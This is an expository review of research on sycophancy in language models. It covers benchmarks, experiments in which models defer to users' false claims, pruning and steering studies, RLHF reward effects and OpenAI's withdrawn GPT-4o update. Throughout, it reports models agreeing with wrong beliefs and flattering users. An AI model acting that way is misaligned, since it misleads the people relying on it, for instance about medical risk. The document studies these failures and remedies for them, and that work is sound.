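| Model | Conversational score | Instructional score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
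| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

A score near zero can be an average of movements in opposite directions. Claude Fable 5 scored +17 on moral claims and +11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition and health. A negative score means the model expressed less belief in a claim when the user seemed to believe it more. This may come from a tendency to correct people and, like a positive shift, it is unwarranted if the user has given no evidence. All seven models scored highest on moral claims.

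The instructional scores show how a model can complete a task without commenting on a false assumption in it. In one example, a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it in the sign. Botas and colleagues kept only messages for which two further judges were each at least 90% certain that the truth mattered. This excluded requests such as debate preparation, where the user doesn't need the model's own view.

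### How far to trust the Pander Score

The judges did well on the researchers' checks. For claims with a known range of reasonable probabilities, such as whether the number of stars in the observable universe is odd, the judged belief fell within that range in 193 of 200 cases. When the judges scored the same replies for a claim and for its opposite, the two probabilities added up to within about three points of 100% on average. Their estimates also correlated with the median human ratings, at 0.77 for the model's belief and 0.83 for the user's belief, where 1 is a perfect match. The human ratings leave out many raters who failed attention checks.

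The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores themselves. Changing the judge did not reverse any clear difference between models, but one judge gave instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other's. Commissioned reports and signs are harder to judge, because the judge must decide whether a sentence expresses the model's belief or only the voice the user asked for. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 978 of the 11,172 messages. Comparing the flagship models only on messages that gave a usable result for all of them hardly changed the rankings.

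Zero is the right score only because the messages were screened for new evidence, and this screen is the least certain part of the method. Two judges checked each message for anything that should change the answer of a capable model with broad public knowledge, and the researchers left out any message that either judge flagged. The judges flagged only 1.6% of the messages, which is expected because the models that wrote them had instructions to avoid such evidence. But human raters found this task confusing. On the 77 messages used for comparison, the judges flagged one and the raters flagged five, with no overlap. Most raters did agree that the messages contained little or no useful evidence, so any evidence the screen missed probably explains only a small part of the higher scores.

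For users who have information the model lacks, the right score would be well above zero. The multiplication rule from Easwaran and colleagues adds the speaker's log-odds to the hearer's. If the doctor's confidence accurately reflects an examination the model has no information about, and both start from even odds, the model's log-odds should move by one unit for each unit of the doctor's, which is a slope of 1, or a Pander Score of 100. The right score is still zero for the relative who repeats what the model said, so a score of 28 is too high for the relative and far too low for the doctor.

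Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well on their test. They advise against using the score as a training target and keep some claims unpublished so that they can detect a model that has learned the test.

### Tests on medical images

Several benchmarks give models an image with text that might mislead them. *EchoBench* (2025) measures how far medical vision-language models, which take both images and text, follow biased suggestions. *MC-CXR* (2026) examines how the context supplied with a chest X-ray disrupts a model's reading. Measuring resistance to misleading text is useful because models in hospitals will receive plenty of it. But if a test contains only misleading text, a model can score best by ignoring all text, and a radiologist who did that would miss the useful information in accurate patient histories.

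Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, varied the text more widely. They gave chest X-rays to a range of models and changed how well the text matched the image, what clinical history the text contained and how they worded the question. The models relied mainly on the text even when the image contained evidence. Irrelevant reports influenced them heavily, and small changes in wording could reverse a correct reading of the image.

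The result for irrelevant reports is the clearest sign of a fault. A report unrelated to the patient's condition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate, whatever the right diagnosis is. The sensitivity to wording is also a fault, but it isn't deference. If a researcher adds "I think it is pneumonia" and the answer changes, they therefore need to find out how often meaningless additions change the answer before attributing the change to deference.

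Relying on the text more than the image can be the right choice. Suppose a model reads X-rays correctly 70% of the time, and the diagnosis on the request form is correct 90% of the time. If the model has to choose one of them, it should follow the form. If a researcher then replaces diagnoses until half of them are wrong, following the form gives only 50% accuracy, even though it would have been the better choice in a hospital. A mismatch test can show which source a model relies on, but not whether it relies on that source too much. Judging that also requires knowing how often each source is right in practice.

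### What a full test needs

A full test needs informed and uninformed users, and each group must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. For example, a test could use 1,000 patients whose X-rays each leave a 30% chance of pneumonia, 300 of whom have it. One part of the test could pair each patient with an informed user who is as reliable as the examining doctor. The model should then raise its estimate to 63% if the user says "I think it is pneumonia" and lower it to about 10% if the user says "I don't think it is".

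Then repeat the test with uninformed users who choose between the two statements at random. Whatever they say, the chance stays at 30%.

The next table gives scores for three imaginary models. Each score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability of pneumonia and the truth, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

| What the model does | Informed users | Uninformed users | Average |
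|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every opinion | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Treats every user as informed | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.214 |
| Updates only for informed users | 0.143 | 0.210 | 0.176 |

The third model looks the same as the one that ignores everybody in a test with only uninformed users, and the same as the one that believes everybody in a test with only informed users. In a test with both groups, the third model is clearly the best, and the other two are almost equally bad.

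The researcher must also match the proportion of right and wrong opinions to what the model knows about the users. If the prompt describes a doctor who has examined the patient, but the researcher makes her wrong half the time, her opinion is worthless in the test and a model loses marks for believing a description that seemed accurate. If she is always right, a model gains by trusting her completely. Users in both groups should write the same sentence, and the earlier conversation should make the difference between them clear, so that the model can't do well just by reacting to certain words.

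The model should give a probability with the user's opinion and, in separate runs, without it. The researcher could then calculate a slope like the Pander Score for each group of users. The slope should be close to zero for the uninformed group and match the value of the evidence for the informed group. A third group could repeat what the model has already said, to test whether the model counts the same evidence twice.

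Existing experiments have parts of this design. Kumaran and colleagues stated how accurate an adviser was, but the adviser was another model, not the user. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, the evidence came from a user but was too clear-cut to show whether a model gives an uncertain opinion the right weight. Shapira and colleagues used both correct and incorrect claims and found that models that adopted more claims from users also adopted more from reliable sources. They recommend that anyone who reports a fall in sycophancy also report how well the model still updates when it should.

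For medical questions, hospital records could supply real opinions in place of constructed ones. Many request forms name a suspected diagnosis, and later tests often show whether it was right. A researcher could use these records to estimate how reliable the doctors' opinions are, then give the same opinions to a model. Patients' guesses would be harder to obtain, because someone would have to ask for them before the patients heard the diagnosis. Real opinions would be worth collecting because real histories improved radiologists' accuracy less than constructed ones did. A model tested only on constructed opinions might likewise seem to use them better than it would in a hospital.

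## Whether models defer to the user or to any claim in the prompt

Suppose a model raises its estimate of the probability of pneumonia from 30% to 60% because a patient wrote "I think it is pneumonia". One explanation is that the model learned to agree with users because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Another is that it gives too much weight to any claim in its prompt. In that case, it would make much the same mistake if the patient wrote "My neighbour thinks it is pneumonia."

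The two explanations call for different remedies. If models defer only to users, developers could train that out without changing the rest of their reasoning. If models give too much weight to any claim in the prompt, a mistaken referral letter or web page will mislead them too, and training them to resist users may also make them ignore a doctor who has examined the patient.

Researchers can test the explanations by changing who makes the claim, how reliable the speaker seems, or who will see the answer.

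| Change to the prompt | If the model seeks approval | If it over-weights claims |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | It moves much less | It moves about as far, or further if the source seems better |
| The source has a better record | Little changes | It moves further |
| The user and a credible source disagree | It sides with the user | It sides with the source |
| The user will never see the answer | It defers less | It defers as before |

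### Earlier work on what models read and what they remember

The idea of over-weighting grew partly out of research on knowledge conflicts. Researchers wanted to know whether a model follows what it learned in training or the text in its prompt, such as a passage from a search engine, when the two disagree.

Early studies found widely different rates of deference to claims in the prompt. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the names in a passage with false ones, models kept to their stored answer 47% of the time. That share fell below 3.6% when Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models 50 to 100 passages at once. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written passages supporting a false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes these differences to the quality and amount of the evidence. But when Xie's group supplied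 evidence on both sides, models tended to keep their stored answer, according to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024).

*Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was less plausible. *Three Regimes* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, but its accuracy fell from 89% to 34% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. Deference to the user's opinion is a poor explanation for this drop, because the false claim came from a passage.

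The source of a passage also affects which claim a model accepts, but repetition can outweigh it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models that normally preferred one kind of source switched to another when its claim appeared more than once. Instructions in the prompt did not fully correct this. These models were counting the same evidence twice, like the model that believes a relative who is repeating the model's own words.

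### The same false claim from different speakers

Shapira and colleagues combined the two lines of research. They tested four frontier models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic) on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. For this part of the study, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own. They then added one sentence in favour of the wrong option that another model picked as the most plausible.

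Depending on the version, the sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a stranger ("I saw another person answer this question, and they picked C"), a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

Claims from every kind of source changed some answers. Experts, reference works and the tool had far more influence than the user, as the over-weighting explanation predicts. When the user only reported that a tool had returned an answer, most models gave that answer nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves. The pattern also held when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" followed by the claim.

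Next, the researchers stated how often the source had been right: 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models adopted its answer more often as that figure rose. Some of this movement is reasonable. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong options, it names a given option 90% of the time when that option is correct and about 1% of the time when another one is, which is a likelihood ratio of 81. For a source that is right 20% of the time, the ratio is still 2.25. Real sources tend to make tempting mistakes, and the researchers had picked a tempting option, so the true ratios would be lower. The models moved in the right direction, but this doesn't show that they moved by the right amount.

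The researchers also tested prompts in which the user disagreed with a source. In one, a university professor and the user gave different wrong answers. When models abandoned their own answer, they switched to that of the professor or other credible source more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is evidence against the idea that models simply agree with the user, though a user who volunteers a professor's opinion may seem willing to be corrected.

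### When the user cannot see the answer

If a model agrees with users to please them, it should agree less often when they won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount under both conditions. The models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and what would affect the score. They also had the models choose between RELAY, an action that earned points only if the user received the reply, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way. In some versions, the better choice depended on who was reading. These checks indicated that the models understood who the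 audience was and could use that information when it mattered.

The models deferred in both conditions, even though a model that relied on the prompt and aimed for a high score had no reason to flatter anyone. This is good evidence against a calculated attempt to win the user over, but it would be stronger if one condition had rewarded the user's approval.

A much larger test of wording supports the same conclusion. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions and phrased the user's opinion in 21 ways. In one phrasing the user added "I will be evaluating your response," and in another, "I always trust AI expertise." If models were trying to win the user's approval, the first should have influenced them more, but average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points.

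### Models that resist users also resist better sources

If models defer to users because they readily accept claims in general, models that defer less to users should also accept fewer claims from other sources. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fits this prediction. Opus 5 was far less likely than Sonnet 5 to adopt a claim, whether it came from a user or a credible source.

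Half of the claims in that comparison were correct, so the adoption rates combine good and bad changes, but they still limit how many of each there could be. Opus 5 followed the credible source 27% of the time, so it accepted at most 54% of the source's corrections, even if it never adopted a mistake. Sonnet 5 followed the source 98% of the time, so it accepted at least 96% of the source's mistakes. Opus 5 changed its answers too rarely if sources like these are usually right, and Sonnet 5 accepted claims with little regard for whether they were correct.

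Models differ in many ways, and one that is more confident in its answers will be less likely to accept claims from any source, so the researchers also changed the behaviour of individual models. They used two system prompts, one of which told the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. With the open-weight models they also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. Neither prompt mentioned experts or textbooks, but models became less likely to accept claims from those sources too. The drop in how often models accepted users' claims correlated with the drop for credible sources, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open-weight ones.

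A high correlation doesn't mean the two falls were equally large. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt removed most of the deference, but every model still accepted real evidence. That evidence was much clearer than "a professor says the answer is C", so the loss may appear mainly when a model has to take somebody's word.

Greater knowledge may also weaken the link. Seo and colleagues found that larger models adopted wrong opinions less often and, in most model families, adopted correct opinions more often. The larger models probably recognised the right answer when someone suggested it. Greater knowledge would help little in the pneumonia example, because the doctor's findings are not in the image and medical knowledge cannot supply them.

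Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a related side effect of steering in one small model, Llama 3 8B. He asked the model to agree or disagree with opposite statements in separate conversations. On some topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering it towards disagreement cut its agreement on these topics by 89%, but also cut its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The two kinds of agreement had mostly different patterns inside the model, but the steering affected both. A more precise method might separate them.

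### Removing the weights that support deference

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without having the same cause. Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by disabling part of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each contains billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers chose 1,000 weights in each model as follows:

1. They collected 512 examples in which the model gave way to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. No expert or reference work appeared in them.
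2. They estimated how much less likely each of these replies would become if a given weight were zero. The average over the examples was the weight's pruning score.
3. They made the same estimate for 512 ordinary examples, half of them factual questions without an opinion and half general instructions. Here they averaged the size of the change in either direction, and protected the weights whose removal would disturb these replies most.
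4. From the remaining weights, they took the 1,000 with the highest pruning scores, ranked within each part of the model, and set them all to zero.

The estimate in steps 2 and 3 uses the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to a reply:

predicted rise in loss = −weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

If a weight is 0.02 and the slope is −5, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1, which makes the reply about 10% less likely. The formula treats each weight separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when several weights change at once. The researchers used it only to choose weights, and then measured how the altered model behaved.

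After the pruning, the rate at which Llama deferred to users on new questions fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the models made almost no difference. The targeted pruning left most other abilities intact, and no score on the general tests of reading, knowledge and coding fell by more than four points.

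But the altered models also learned less from reliable sources. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| A reliable source suggests the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

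A shift of 6.14 would raise an answer's probability from 1% to 82%, while a shift of 2.86 would raise it only to 15%. For Llama, the pruning therefore weakened useful corrections by 53% and deference to the user's mistakes by only 35%. Qwen did better, with useful corrections weakened by 25% and deference by 42%. The comparison is rough because the corrections involve questions the model had first got wrong, but it suggests that models can differ a lot in how much useful correction they lose when deference is reduced.

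The researchers then chose 1,000 weights again, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. Of these weights, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the first set. As a baseline, they repeated the original selection with new examples of deference to users, and 70% of the weights matched in Qwen and 85% in Llama. A selection based on recalling facts, with no claims in the prompt, shared only about 1% of its weights with the first set.

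An overlap of a third is far too large to be chance, and the pruning shows that the weights affect both behaviours. But the overlap is less than half of that between repeated selections, so part of the model may respond specifically to users. The result may also depend on the prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the components that move information between words. In that work, some heads that favoured the text in the prompt switched to favouring stored knowledge when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

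### What remains specific to the user

Over-weighting any claim in the prompt explains only part of why models defer to users. In Shapira and colleagues' own tests, an unsupported claim swayed models more often when it came from the user than from a neutral stranger. A small difference might be reasonable, since a user who reports that "a friend thought the answer was C" may have misremembered. But Atwell and colleagues found a user-specific shift in all six models they tested, using prompts in which "I" and "Maria" gave the same reason for the same belief.

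*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models with about seven billion weights each. When a user endorsed a wrong answer, the models agreed 64% of the time on average, and "I believe" had more effect than "They believe". Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made little difference. The models' internal patterns for users of different expertise largely overlapped, so the models had little basis for treating those users differently.

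That last finding fits neither explanation well. A model that weighed claims by their apparent support should give more weight to a professor's claim than to a beginner's. Seo and colleagues also found that a user's claim of expertise changed accuracy by at most two points, although a user who was "very sure" had more influence than one who was "not very sure". *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) used prompts that quoted a named expert and estimated how much each word influenced the answer. In four of five models, the assertion itself ("the correct answer is A") accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when the model adopted the expert's answer than when it did not. These models seem to respond strongly to a confident assertion and only weakly to some of the reasons for believing it.

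Whether a model accepts a claim also depends on how the claim is presented. *Challenging the Evaluator* gave eight models an argument against their own answer, either as a user's follow-up or beside the original answer for the model to judge. Seven of the eight accepted the argument more often from the user. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, accepted it 65% of the time as a follow-up and 41% in the side-by-side comparison. On average, the models accepted a blunt "The answer should be C" 84.5% of the time, but a full chain of reasoning only 56.1%. The prompt containing the full reasoning asked the model to assess it, which may have made the model more careful, but models still shouldn't give a bare assertion more weight than an argument.

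Training for approval could have caused this extra influence, even if models no longer tailor their answers to win approval. A model repeatedly rewarded for agreeing with users may learn a general habit of accepting what they say. A sentence about a private grader won't remove that habit, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The private-grader experiment tests whether the model adjusts to its audience, so it can't rule out this explanation.

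Approval training can't be the whole cause either. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, and even the least deferential agreed with the user's wrong answer 47% of the time. Two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, had only been trained to predict text. However, those two could answer few of the questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon. A better test would compare a capable model before and after approval training, and measure at each stage how much more its answers shift toward a user's claim than toward a stranger's.

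The approval explanation may fit flattery better than factual errors. Shapira and colleagues' pruning did not reliably reduce overly positive feedback on people's work. The rate went from 49% to 50% for Llama and from 42% to 48% for Qwen. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly argues that agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user are separate behaviours.

### Going along with what a speaker takes for granted

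A third reason people often accept a claim is to keep a conversation going. If someone asks "How long will her pneumonia last?", the easiest reply is a number of weeks, which accepts that she has pneumonia. Linguists use the term "accommodation" for accepting what a speaker takes for granted. It is usually harmless, because most of what people take for granted is true. Epistemic vigilance is the opposing skill of checking whether a speaker is reliable and a claim is believable.

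Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in epistemic vigilance. They cite Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), who use accommodation and vigilance to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. On this view, a model can accept a false claim without evaluating it or seeking approval.

Accommodation could explain why all 18 models Botas and colleagues tested went along with users' assumptions more readily when given a task. It may also explain the strongest effect Seo and colleagues found. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" with a wrong answer as X, average accuracy fell 29 points, from 57% to 28%. Quoting an expert lowered it by only 16 points. As Seo and colleagues point out, the wording may have changed the task, since a model could reasonably read the second sentence as a request to repeat the group's view.

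A researcher could test for accommodation by asking one copy of a model "I think it is pneumonia. Is it?" and another copy "How long will her pneumonia last?" Both users believe the diagnosis, but only the first asks the model to judge it. Suppose the second copy accepts the diagnosis more often, and the result is the same when the question comes from a form that nobody will read. Then the model needs to get better at noticing the claims inside a question, and making it less inclined to agree with users or more skeptical of the claims it does notice would not fix the problem.

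## Training on approval and training to ignore opinions

How a model responds to a user's opinion depends partly on what its developer rewarded in training. Many developers reward replies that people approve of. Some researchers have instead trained models to give the same answer whatever the user thinks. Neither approach accounts for how much evidence the user's opinion provides.

### A bonus for agreeing

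Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a correct yes-or-no answer and an extra λ points for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right. The user says "I think it is pneumonia", and the model, having allowed for any evidence in that sentence, puts the probability of pneumonia at p. Agreeing earns p + λ points on average, and disagreeing earns 1 − p. The model therefore scores best by agreeing whenever

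p > (1 − λ) ÷ 2

A bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold for agreeing from 50% to 25%. The guessing patient's opinion leaves the probability of pneumonia at 30%, so agreeing with him earns 0.8 and disagreeing earns 0.7, and the model tells him he has pneumonia. If he had said "I don't think it is pneumonia", the model would have agreed with that too. With this bonus, the user's opinion determines the answer whenever the chance of pneumonia is between 25% and 75%.

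A threshold of 25% would suit someone for whom a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they suspected pneumonia. But the bonus sets the threshold at 25% for a user who suspects pneumonia and 75% for one who doubts it, and 75% would suit only someone for whom a false alarm is the worse mistake. The bonus changes the threshold according to what the user will approve of, regardless of the user's interests. The woman leaving tomorrow for a place with no hospital should see a doctor if her risk is above 10%, but if she doubts that she has pneumonia, the model will tell her she is right even when her risk is 30%.

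### What raters prefer

Such a bonus can arise unintentionally from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this was one of the best predictors of their choices. But people also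 favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception sounded more plausible. They were judging replies to someone else and could not look anything up, so when they chose the wrong reply, it may often have been because they didn't know the answer rather than because they liked agreement. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

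*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The researchers used a language model to grade users' claims and the replies in three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, who judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment has choices by people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one.

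| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A preference for agreeing with valid factual claims is harmless in itself. The 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is worrying because voters there strongly favoured agreement with users who were wrong about moral or personal matters. Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement with such users, so the bias is not universal. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement in general earns reward, and the model might then agree with invalid claims too.

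An automated judge can have a similar bias. The same researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as the judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

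### How training amplifies a preference

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. If every agreeing reply earns one reward and every correcting reply earns another, this gives

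new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with approval in place of evidence.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim in 20% of its replies before this training, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual method of turning comparisons into rewards, the reward gap between the two replies is the log-odds of that preference, or about 0.41. After training, the model will agree in 27% of its replies if β is 1 and in 65% if β is 5. If β is 10, it will agree in 94%, so the raters' mild preference has become near-constant agreement. A model that firmly rejects the claim is better protected. If it agrees in only 1% of its replies before training, it will agree in 7% afterward when β is 5.

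Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive gap, because the gap depends on the average log-odds. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The strong preference against agreement in the tenth comparison slightly outweighs the nine mild preferences for it, so the average gap is just below zero.

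The researchers tested the mechanism by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the rest. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for Claude 2's preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

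Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also suspect that the bias is strongest when the people who ask the questions also judge the replies, because they are likely to believe the mistakes in their own questions. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example it equals the gap of 0.41, so the model still agrees in 20% of its replies after training. They prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while meeting that condition. They did not train a model with it, but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use the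 correction, a developer would need to know which claims in the training data are false and be able to detect agreement reliably.

Too large a penalty would also discourage warranted updating, because the model has no way to identify a doctor's false opinions in advance. In the points system with a bonus of 0.5, a penalty of 1 point for agreeing with a false claim brings the threshold for agreeing back to exactly 50%. A penalty of 3 points raises it to 70%, so the model will contradict the examining doctor even though her opinion has raised the probability of pneumonia to 63%.

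### The update OpenAI withdrew

A developer can give approval too much weight by accident, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

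In the points system, this would be like cutting the reward for a correct answer while keeping the bonus the same. If a correct answer earned only half a point, a half-point bonus would make the model agree with every claim that had any chance of being true.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

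OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To find out how much the thumbs ratings contributed, it would have to compare versions trained with and without them. Many of the faults it describes, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, also have little to do with questions of fact.

### Training a model to ignore opinions

Opinion-invariance training aims to make a model give the same answer whatever opinion the user states. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, did this with examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. They turned items from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the model learned to give the correct answer either way. The researchers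 left out claims that the model got wrong when the prompt included no opinion, because a model can't learn that the truth is independent of the opinion if it doesn't know the truth.

They then tested the models on false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected these sums almost every time when no opinion was given, but tended to accept them when a professor of mathematics agreed with them. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected them almost every time, even when the professor agreed with them. The smallest model accepted them all, with or without the professor's opinion. On political and other questions without a correct answer, the models repeated the user's view about 5% to 10% less often than before.

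Under Bayes' rule, a model should ignore the user's opinion in this training data, because users are as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one. But every user is a professor with a PhD in linguistics, giving an opinion on a claim that the prompt labels as being about linguistics. A model that treated these examples as representative of the world would conclude that experts' opinions are no evidence of what is true in their own field.

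That lesson does little harm on settled facts. If a model is 99% sure of an answer and someone as reliable as the examining doctor disagrees, it should still be 96% sure. The lesson does harm if the model also applies it to the doctor's opinion about a patient. Wei and colleagues kept only claims the model could already judge, so their examples never included an opinion that should have changed its answer.

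Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's own answers as the target:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its reply.
2. They added a sentence to the question in which the user prefers a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. They trained the model to give its original reply to the altered question.

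A second version of the method trains the model's internal activity, instead of its reply, to stay close to what it was for the original question. The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | After training on replies | After training on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
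| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

Accuracy on questions without an opinion changed by less than three percentage points in every case. Training the model on its own replies also avoids using outdated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90% to 66% when the researchers trained it on replies from the much older GPT-3.5.

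The method doesn't require known correct answers, but it also trains a model to keep its mistakes. If the model misreads an X-ray, the training target is the same misreading, whatever the doctor says. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this, because the user's suggestion was always wrong.

### When the users in training are always wrong

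The user's suggestion was always wrong in the training examples too, so a model could also learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Suppose a developer trains a model on yes-or-no questions about X-rays, with users who are wrong 90% of the time. In that training set, "I think it is pneumonia" has a likelihood ratio of one ninth. A model that learned this ratio would lower its estimate of the probability of pneumonia from 30% to about 4.5% when the examining doctor suggested that diagnosis. If the users were always wrong, the model could get every question right by contradicting them, without using the images.

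Consistency training weakens this incentive slightly, because the model's original reply sometimes matches the user's wrong suggestion. But if the model is right 90% of the time on its own, that can happen in at most 10% of the examples.

Training data can include users who are right, so that the model doesn't learn always to disagree. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) does this with two training examples for each trivia question, one in which the user believes the correct answer and one in which the user believes a wrong one.

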